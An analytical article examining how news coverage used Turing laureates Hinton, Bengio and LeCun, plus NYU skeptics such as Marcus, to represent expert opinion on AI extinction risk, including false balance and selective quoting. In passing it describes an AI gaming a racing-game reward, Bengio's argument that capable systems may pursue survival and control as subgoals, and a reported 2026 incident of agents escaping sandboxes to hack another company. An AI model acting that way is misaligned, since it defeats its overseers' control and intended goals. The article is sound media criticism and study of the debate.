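# How news coverage used divided Turing Award winners and New York University skeptics to represent expert opinion on AI risk

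## Who are the scientists in this story and what do they disagree about?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, which journalists liken to a Nobel Prize for computing. Their research underlies today's artificial intelligence. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun has ridiculed the warning. Many news stories about the dangers of AI have set Hinton and Bengio against LeCun, and other doubters in the coverage have come from New York University (NYU), where LeCun is a professor. Readers are left wondering what the rest of the field thinks.

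Surveys are a direct way to ask researchers that question, but the results can be distorted by response bias, which occurs when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Content analysis is the coding and counting of features across many news articles, such as whom reporters quote. It can show whose views readers saw.

### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. Existential risk is narrower and covers only the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential.

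A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). His p(doom) could be higher, because that figure covers only extinction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and surveys that use different ones get different dates for its arrival. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, when machines surpass people. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a program that developers trained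 to collect as many points as possible in a racing game, assuming it would learn to win. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

The word "skeptic" covers two positions that are easy to confuse. A risk skeptic thinks catastrophic risk from AI is very small or not worth worrying about now. A capability skeptic doubts that current AI methods will reach human-level ability, but may still worry about the risk.

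A proxy is a person or small group whose views a journalist takes to represent a whole field. False balance means giving opposing views equal room when expert opinion or evidence is not evenly divided. If nine in ten specialists agree and a story quotes one from each side, readers will probably think specialists are evenly split. Nobody can tell whether a story that pairs Hinton with LeCun gives false balance without knowing how opinion among AI researchers is divided.

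### The prize and the nickname

The three laureates became known for their work on neural networks, software loosely modeled on the brain that learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. The approach was unfashionable for much of their careers. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that it was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972. Faster chips and the abundance of data online later made the networks far more powerful, leading to large advances in machine translation and in recognizing objects and people in photographs.

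The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, gives the Turing Award each year. ACM (2019) announced on March 27, 2019 that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had won the 2018 prize for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks, which have many layers, a critical part of computing. The winners shared $1 million. The society titled its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". Bloomberg News called them "godfathers" the same day in *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), and Fortune wrote of the "godfathers of deep learning" on April 2.

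The winners therefore got the nickname for their engineering work. The award citation contains nothing about forecasting or AI safety, and the press had not yet sorted the winners into camps. But LeCun co-wrote an article in *Scientific American* that year arguing that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover. His public quarrel with the other two became a news story only in 2023, four years after the nickname came into use.

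### What Hinton and Bengio fear

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 so he could speak more freely about the harms of AI. Hinton said then that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people.

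Hinton worries most about what a superintelligent machine would do if people stood in its way. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, a conversation published on November 20, 2026, he told Kennedy (2026) that there is "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that a superintelligent system that saw people as an obstacle "could easily get rid of us". He also thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, which could bring superintelligence sooner. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, which is a personal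 judgment. But the bus argument holds even if the number is much too high, since a 3% chance of a crash would also keep most people off the bus.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and of LawZero, an organization that does research on safer AI. In Bengio's account, developers give a system goals and rewards, and a capable system works out intermediate steps, or subgoals, for reaching them. Controlling its surroundings and staying in operation both help with almost any goal. Brookings quotes him calling the subgoal of survival "the most dangerous scenario". *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 12, 2026) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity within ten years.

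Bengio's mood has varied more than his reputation as an alarmist would suggest. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". He did not think a technical solution would be enough, since even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Fortune, 2026). By November 24 he was again warning of a race, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The statements are compatible, since he could believe both that a fix exists and that companies are moving too fast to adopt it.

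### Why LeCun disagrees

LeCun is the Jacob T. Schwartz Professor at NYU and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Before that he spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its AI research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist. He confirmed his departure on November 18, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to partner with AMI Labs but not to invest in it.

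LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly from huge quantities of text. He thinks human-level AI needs "world models" that learn from video, sound and other data about physical surroundings. By April 2026 the company had raised over $1 billion to build them. That month, according to Brown University (2026), he called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a financial interest in being right about this, but his opinion predates it. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called language models an "off-ramp" from the highway to intelligent machines, while his employer, Meta, was building them. He also conceded that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent".

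At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, but he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He gives two main reasons. The first is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which he traces to the evolution of social, hierarchical species. He offers orangutans as an example of a clever animal without that desire. The second is that engineers can hard-wire objectives and guardrails into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He compares this to making jet aircraft safe, which took decades of careful refinement and would have looked impossible to someone in 1930.

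LeCun uses the orangutan example to respond to the fear that machines will want power for its own sake. Bengio's argument does not depend on that premise, because survival and control may be useful to a machine with any goal. To answer Bengio, LeCun has to rely on the guardrails, which are still only a proposal. He told TIME that the field does not "even have a good design" for a superintelligent system yet.

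The comparison with jets depends on whether people can learn from failures along the way. TIME added an editor's note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Hinton objects to using that method with AI because "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." LeCun's answer is that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and seize control. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers the October 12, 2026 event in Seoul where he made this argument and said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Much of the dispute is about whether the first serious failures will be small and visible enough for engineers to correct, as LeCun's analogy requires, or whether the first will be the loss of control itself.

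In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident did not settle the disagreement. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done what they were asked inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. Constantin reported that Hinton, in an interview the *Guardian* ran on October 13, recalled people dismissing rogue agents as science fiction a few years earlier. LeCun's position depends on such failures being survivable, and this one was. But it happened at a leading laboratory that was trying to prevent it, which is closer to what Hinton and Bengio have been warning about.

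### The two public texts of 2023

The scientists took public positions in response to two short documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter described "an out-of-control race" and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. Bengio signed on March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and his name came first on the list. He explained in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. LeCun rejected the proposal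 and asked, "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?"

Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the second text, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30, 2023. The statement says that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and places that danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. When the statement appeared, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun had not. Roose reported that the organizers kept it short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could sign together. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced Hinton and Bengio in its first sentence as Turing Award winners.

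The March letter contains a demand that would have halted work at the leading laboratories, and few people from those laboratories signed it. The May statement contains no policy proposals, and the laboratories' chief executives did sign it. Counting signatures on either document as votes for "AI is dangerous" hides this difference.

### How soon, how dangerous and what to do

Coverage of the laureates often conflated the questions of when AI will match people, how dangerous it will then be, and what governments and companies should do in the meantime. An answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

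Hinton and LeCun disagree about timing. Hinton said in October 2026 that humanity has "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" it is creating. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI "is not going to be an event" and would take "years, maybe decades". When TIME asked LeCun why he differed from Hinton and Bengio, he first said that Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun believes they are. In Seoul, LeCun still said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, but he now made an exception for mathematics and software development.

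LeCun is both a capability skeptic and a risk skeptic, so his doubts about language models can easily sound more reassuring about extinction than they are. If he is right that the industry has taken a wrong turn, the danger is further off and there is more time to prepare. But his confidence that the machines will be safe when they do come rests on the separate arguments about dominance and guardrails. Someone could also hold the opposite combination of views, expecting AGI within two years and thinking it will be easy to control.

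People who agree about the danger disagree about policy. The executives who signed the May statement kept building the technology, while Hinton wants to slow development down. In May 2023, Bengio argued that governments should register and audit companies that make powerful systems, and that the people who work on those systems should receive ethical training and certification. Both men later signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported. LeCun told an online audience in 2023 that he was "all for regulating products" that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research. He also considers the warnings harmful, and told Axios in May 2026 that some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would cause human extinction (*AI godfather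 Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*).

They are sometimes closer on practical measures than their insults suggest. Constantin reported that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for a global authority that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures. LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, blames them on bad containment.

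## How did reporters turn three prizewinners into two sides?

The press did not at first present the disagreement as a contest between the laureates. On May 3, 2023, Hinton, who had just left Google, spoke by video to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Matt O'Brien covered the talk for the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, and Courthouse News ran his story as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. O'Brien also spoke to Bengio, who said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but thought Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person". That day, Bengio worried most that people would use chatbots for disinformation and cyberattacks. O'Brien mentioned LeCun once, as the third winner of the prize, and did not quote him.

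The doubters in the story were Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere. Their objections had little in common. Mitchell objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and other harm AI was already doing "to worry about something farther off". Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, thought the fear of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what those models can do. O'Brien added that Hinton had invested in Cohere.

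These four people held four different positions, which had nothing to do with who had won the prize. But Fortune ran nearly the same text that day under a headline about "grim warnings" from AI luminaries, with the qualification that "not everyone thinks the situation is so dire". A reader who saw only the headline would have thought there were two camps.

### A takeover "within minutes"

LeCun became the leading doubter the following month. On June 13, 2023, he talked about the fear of superintelligent machines at a Paris event where Meta, then his employer, showed reporters its latest research. The BBC's story, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, has the remark in full. LeCun called it "just preposterously ridiculous" to think that scientists would switch on a system "that is going to take over the world within minutes". Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers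 ‘preposterous’*, reported from the same event that LeCun was dismissing one scenario, in which people create a superintelligence by accident and lose control of it before they notice.

Reporters broadened the remark as they repeated it. In its second sentence, the BBC applied the phrase to some experts' fears of AI "posing a threat to humanity". Taylor applied it to the whole concept of a grave threat. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* applied it to talk of an existential threat and placed LeCun "in stark contrast" to Hinton and Bengio. An ABC News report from July, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), left out the words "within minutes" and said LeCun called the fear of any AI takeover ridiculous.

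The longer versions stayed close to LeCun's conclusion. In April he had tweeted that an AI takeover was a "very, very low-probability" event, and in October 2024 he was still dismissing the worry, according to TechCrunch's *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’* (2024). But readers did not learn that his objection was to the suddenness of the takeover. Hinton and Bengio could have replied that their fears do not depend on its happening in minutes, but "preposterously ridiculous" on its own gave them no argument to answer.

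Kahn included more of LeCun's argument. LeCun told the reporters that people who called current language models unsafe were right, but that the models were "not the future" and the field would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Kahn also pointed out that Meta had a commercial interest in the argument. The company was giving away many of its models, and LeCun was opposing proposals to license the training of very large ones.

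Unlike most of this coverage, Taylor's story includes a survey, but only of chief executives. Of the 119 who answered at a Yale University summit, including the heads of companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and 58% said that could never happen and they were not worried. Taylor began by writing that business leaders, technologists and AI experts "are divided". She had figures for the business leaders, but for the scientists who built the technology she had only the three laureates. A reader could easily assume that researchers, whom the survey did not cover, were split in the same way as the executives.

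### Two interviews and some tweets

The New Statesman, a British magazine, covered the dispute more fully in its issue of June 21, 2023. Its writer visited Hinton at home in London and interviewed Bengio, but took LeCun's side of the argument mostly from Twitter, which made the profile lopsided. It included Hinton's admissions that he believed his own warning "intellectually" but not emotionally, and that he was not confident of any of his conclusions. LeCun appeared in one-line dismissals. The writer introduced him as the one major researcher who thought the fears "entirely unfounded", although the profile also quotes his April tweet, in which he gave a takeover a low but nonzero probability.

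The profile quotes three other academics, whose opinions are milder than those of the laureates. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, thought people could no longer dismiss the risks "out of hand". Michael Luck of King's College London said existential risk was "not the most pressing question" and worried more about bias in systems that companies already use to make decisions. David Barber of University College London had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but did not "get a visceral sense of them". Their comments show that some researchers hold intermediate views, but not how many.

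The writer had trouble placing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The profile puts him alongside LeCun because of a remark from July 2022 that no existing system had "one iota of consciousness or sentience". But a machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous, and Hassabis had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction three weeks before the issue came out. He could consistently think that the models at the time were harmless and that later ones might not be, a view with no obvious place in a story with two sides.

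The profile also shows how recently one of the sides had formed. In a 2017 talk, Bengio told his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI. When the writer said this sounded like LeCun in 2023, Bengio agreed that he "used to say the same thing" until ChatGPT surprised him. This exchange is more informative than a count of laureates on each side because it shows what sort of evidence changed one laureate's mind.

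### The contest on a stage

The day after that issue's date, the laureates took their disagreement to the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes on a motion. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell in the AP story), argued against it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes a sold-out house at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner and LeCun as an NYU professor and Meta's chief AI scientist.

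The debate format required LeCun and Mitchell to argue for a single "no", but they disagreed with each other about a good deal. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, compared the four speakers' answers to a list of questions. He said he was "heavily biased" toward Bengio and Tegmark, so his account of their opponents needs some caution. By that account, LeCun accepts that superintelligence is possible and trusts people not to build an unsafe one. Mitchell thinks AI will remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. If human-level AI arrived next year, it would seriously weaken Mitchell's argument but not LeCun's.

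Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. Agreement was 61% in the early figures and 64% in the final ones, with 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

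That is weak evidence that they were more persuasive. Nobody has published how many people answered the email, so response bias may explain the change. Even if everyone had answered, the larger side had more people to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched, agreement would have fallen from 67% to just under 64%, which is the result the organizers reported. Munk Debates (2023) later shared an article from The Hub, a Canadian news site, with a headline that gave the opposite interpretation of the same vote, that the crowd considered AI an existential threat. According to the accompanying summary, only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But three points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions.

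The voters were members of the public who had come to watch a debate, so their votes don't show what scientists think. The one figure about researchers came from Bengio, and von Wendt at first misreported it, listing 10% to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to correct him. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and Bengio had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

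### Old friends on Facebook and X

In October 2023 LeCun asked on Facebook for experts who did not believe in AI extinction threats to speak up. He evidently thought there were more of them than the public was hearing from. Bengio replied, and the two argued in the comments. Although LeCun had asked to hear from other experts, The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported the exchange as a dispute between two of the three godfathers. It added Hinton in an aside, as a member of "Team AI Might Kill Us All".

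Later that month the argument expanded to include Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Ng had told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. Hinton answered him on X, LeCun joined in, and they commented on one another's posts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the debate "clearly places" Hinton and Bengio on one side and Ng and LeCun on the other, which made the split two against two instead of two against one. It also counted Ng among the "godfathers", although he had not shared the prize.

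VentureBeat's quotations show that Ng and LeCun were making different accusations. LeCun wrote that "lying" was a big word he had not used, and that he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. Lying about a risk and overestimating it call for different responses from a regulator. The sides also changed with the question. VentureBeat also reported that a year earlier Hinton and LeCun had both defended their methods against Gary Marcus and other critics who thought the technology had "hit a wall".

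VentureBeat also reported that during the exchange LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and a reminder that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends.

### How a "godfathers spar" story works

Business Insider published *Threat or not?* after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. Its full headline describes the "Godfathers of AI" as sparring. The story is useful to analyze because it consists almost entirely of that pairing.

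The article opens by asking whether AI will take over humanity or prove "a blessing in disguise". It reports that some people believe the first and others are more optimistic, but gives no idea how many hold each view. It then mentions the shared Turing Award and reports that the three winners' views on the future of AI "diverge sharply". Because the three men share the prize, readers have no reason to think one understands the technology better than another, and so no way to choose between them.

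The article then leaves Bengio out. One part is about Hinton, who is "afraid of his own creation", and the other is about LeCun, who is "in favour of AI". By the end they are "the two Godfathers". Readers saw an even split because the article omitted Bengio's opinion, which would have made it two to one. Neither ratio would be evidence about other researchers, since the prize was for engineering.

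A person can also fit both labels, afraid of AI and in favor of it. When O'Brien asked Hinton in 2023 about his investment in Cohere, Hinton said he was keeping it because language models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere.

An editor created the sparring by combining quotes from separate sources. Hinton's words come from the *Independent*, *MIT Technology Review*, the CBS program *60 Minutes*, Reuters and an earlier Business Insider interview. LeCun's come from *Wired*, the BBC, the Paris event and a post on X. Neither man answers the other anywhere in the article. LeCun's remark that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and an AI cannot was a reply to Elon Musk. The article also reuses his phrase "preposterously ridiculous" sixteen months after he said it, presenting it as a comment on "fears around AI" in general. It mentions that Hinton thinks the threat may never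 materialize and that LeCun thinks machines may eventually surpass people, but it doesn't discuss either concession further.

The article concludes that the two men's views "echo larger tensions in the tech industry", but nothing in it supports generalizing from two people to a whole field. It cites no survey and no fourth researcher with an opinion on the danger. The closest it comes is Hinton's remark that "quite a few good researchers" expect AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years, which is one side's impression of what others think about capability. Readers who came away believing that scientists were evenly split would have inferred it themselves from the views of two people.

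### New people on the worried side

By then LeCun was also arguing with someone who had not won the prize. In mid-2025 he wrote on Threads, Meta's rival to X, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a "doomer" who kept working on AGI anyway, and that Amodei either was dishonest or had a superiority complex. The Decoder, an AI news site, took this insult from one man to another as evidence of "how sharply the AI community is split".

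In January 2026, Fortune (2026) divided the experts differently again in its coverage of the World Economic Forum in Davos. It put Hassabis and LeCun on one side and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic on the other, over how close AI had come to human-level intelligence. Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" it, and LeCun thought language models would never get there. LeCun had predicted in 2023 that the field would soon abandon language models, but the same article described them as underpinning all the leading AI systems.

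On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The posts reached over 100 million people.

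Three outlets covered the story differently that week. Huamani (2026) reported the resignation for the AP in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained p(doom) to people who had never heard of it. Lichtenberg (2026) asked in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread when earlier ones had not.

| | Huamani (AP) | Axios | Lichtenberg (Fortune) |
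|---|---|---|---|
| People warning, besides Coxon | Two unnamed Anthropic employees, Senator Bernie Sanders | Hubinger, Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board | Hubinger, two more Anthropic researchers, Hinton, people who had left the laboratories earlier |
| People doubting the danger | Unnamed "skeptics" who suspect marketing | None | None |
| Probabilities | None | From 10% to 25% | Over 10%, and 10% to 20% |
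| Surveys | None | None | Public polls on data centers |

None of the three stories includes LeCun or names any other scientist who thinks the danger is small. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, published a reply to the coverage, but these stories include no such reply. They quoted people because those people were worried, which made expert opinion look nearly unanimous. The stories had no better evidence for that impression than the godfathers stories had for an even split.

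The probabilities in the Axios story are hard to compare, although listing them together makes them look like estimates of the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Hinton's is for extinction over decades. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could stop well short of extinction. Musk, whose figure is up to 20%, is an entrepreneur and not an AI researcher. Axios did warn readers that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", which fairly describes all four figures.

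Lichtenberg was more careful about what the attention proved, noting that more senior people had said much the same thing before. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thought the timing was different now because many Americans had since turned against data centers. He also used an idea from economists called an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true and false claims alike, so Coxon's huge audience was not a reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton. Similarly, hearing for three years that the laureates Hinton and LeCun disagree could make an even split seem like an established fact about the field.

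Lichtenberg's article also comes closest of the three to giving a head count. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The list of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

### LeCun against Amodei

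Three weeks later, on October 1, 2026, Fortune published Forlini's interview with LeCun in a New York café. The story begins as the godfathers stories always had, with the three men and their prize. Forlini wrote that LeCun was the only one of them "not deeply concerned" about the risks of AI. But Hinton and Bengio play little part in the rest of the story. LeCun mainly criticized Amodei, whom he called "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also criticized effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has done much to promote concern about extinction and that he considers "super toxic".

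In the text, Forlini reported separately that the interviewee was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. The headline combined the two statements into "zero concerns" about human extinction. This does little to misrepresent him, since "not at all" is hardly milder. But the remark about the incidents is a judgment on past events, which security specialists can check, while the remark about extinction is a forecast. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, summarized the interview the next day and kept the two statements separate.

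Forlini also reported a point of agreement that the headline left out. LeCun thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher had said the same that week, citing it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

In Argentina, *Está delirando* (Bruno, 2026) presented the interview as a harsh exchange between two world figures in AI, though LeCun had been talking to a reporter, not to Amodei. The French site Developpez.com went further in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, describing the whole debate over existential risk as a head-on clash between the two men's visions. In late November LeCun attacked Amodei again, this time for "medieval obscurantism" about models that anyone can download, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights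 Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

Staff at the laboratories had partly replaced the laureates in news coverage. Coxon and Hubinger made the news in September, but reporters who wanted an opponent for LeCun chose Amodei, who runs a company. Some reporters left out LeCun as well. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published a week after Coxon's post, set Amodei against Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hinton stayed in the coverage throughout. Axios used his estimate to show that Hubinger's was not eccentric, and Hinton was still giving interviews about extinction in November.

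The change brought in people with better knowledge of the newest systems. Hubinger, unlike Hinton, sees Anthropic's unreleased models. It also made motives harder to ignore. Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and skeptics suspected that frightening talk made its products seem more powerful. LeCun had a rival technology to sell. Readers who in 2023 could at least compare two professors with the same prize now often had to choose between competitors. Anthropic's employees are also no better a sample of the field than three prizewinners, since people who worry about AI have had a particular reason to work at a company that describes itself as the safety-minded one.

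### The case for the reporters

The quarrel between the prizewinners was real. LeCun asked for doubters to come forward, Bengio answered him in public, and both men agreed to argue before a paying audience. At the Paris event, LeCun suggested that Hinton and Bengio were guilty of a failure of imagination. Hinton also treated LeCun as the voice of the opposition. When the New Statesman's writer asked him for the strongest argument against his own position, he began, "Yann thinks its rubbish."

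Reporters would also have struggled to find better sources. The speakers had helped invent the methods in question and had followed one another's work for decades, so neither side could accuse the other of not understanding how a neural network learns. Their disagreement suggests that the skill needed to build these systems does not settle where they will lead. A reader who had heard only from Hinton might reasonably have assumed that it did. In the coverage of Coxon, by contrast, no reporter felt obliged to find a critic like LeCun, so readers got a list of alarming percentages and no named person to dispute them.

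This is a good defense of a story about Hinton and LeCun, but a weaker one of Taylor's opening line that AI experts "are divided" or The Decoder's description of a split community, because those statements are about thousands of people and the reporters had asked only a few. Nobody can expect a reporter with one afternoon to write a story to poll researchers, which takes months, but a few more phone calls are possible. O'Brien found Mitchell and Gomez on the day of Hinton's talk, and the New Statesman found three academics whose opinions fell between the extremes.

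Reporters can also ask famous people where they agree. In August 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) covered a joint appearance in Las Vegas by Hinton, Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It reported their common ground on cybersecurity, jobs and education as well as their differences. Reporters could have done the same with Hinton and LeCun at any time since 2023. Both expect machines to become more intelligent than people, which would have surprised most readers enough to justify a headline.

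## What did the New York University professors say, and whom did they speak for?

Gary Marcus, Kyunghyun Cho, Julian Togelius and LeCun, four of the academics whom reporters quoted against warnings of extinction, held posts at NYU. They made different claims, though readers who noticed the shared affiliation could have taken them for a school of thought. Marcus spent the same years asking governments to regulate AI strictly.

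### Gary Marcus

Marcus, an emeritus professor, studied child psychology for years before founding Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber later bought. In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, he gave an interview in San Francisco to the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the story under the headline *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, which sounds more certain than he was. The Taipei Times ran a fuller version, in which he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because nobody had described a concrete way for it to happen.

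Marcus did worry, however, that people were building systems they could not control very well. For example, someone might use AI to cause mayhem in the financial markets, and Americans might blame Russia and end up in a nuclear war. A reader who saw only the headline would have missed that Marcus thought AI could lead to a catastrophe, even though he doubted the existential risk.

His signatures don't make his views clear either. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause but not the May statement. He told a Senate hearing that he had taken the letter "spiritually not literally", CIO Dive reported. He wasn't sure that anyone needed to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he liked the letter's emphasis on safety and reliability. About the May statement, he asked why people who really believed in existential risk were working on the technology at all.

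Marcus is skeptical of the technology's capabilities, which is a large part of why he wants to regulate it. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, an April talk, Marcus (2023) argued that companies were putting untrustworthy systems into daily life too fast, and called for a global nonprofit body to regulate them. At the Senate hearing in May, he asked for a national or international agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was also testifying, supported the idea. LeCun has similar doubts about language models but sees no point in regulating research.

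In September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news, Marcus responded to a television interview in which Coxon told Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) rejected that forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but defended Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career. He thought Coxon was well placed to report what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He saw less reason to trust those staff on how the world works outside their technical specialty, and complained that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between the two.

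Marcus argues against extinction by 2030 by listing what it would require. Machines would have to want to take over, which he doesn't expect soon. They would have to be superintelligent, which he thinks they are not yet but presumably will be eventually. People would have to fail to unplug them. Even granting all this, Marcus has never seen anyone explain with "nuance and sophistication" how the machines would kill every human being. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he found it weak on this point.

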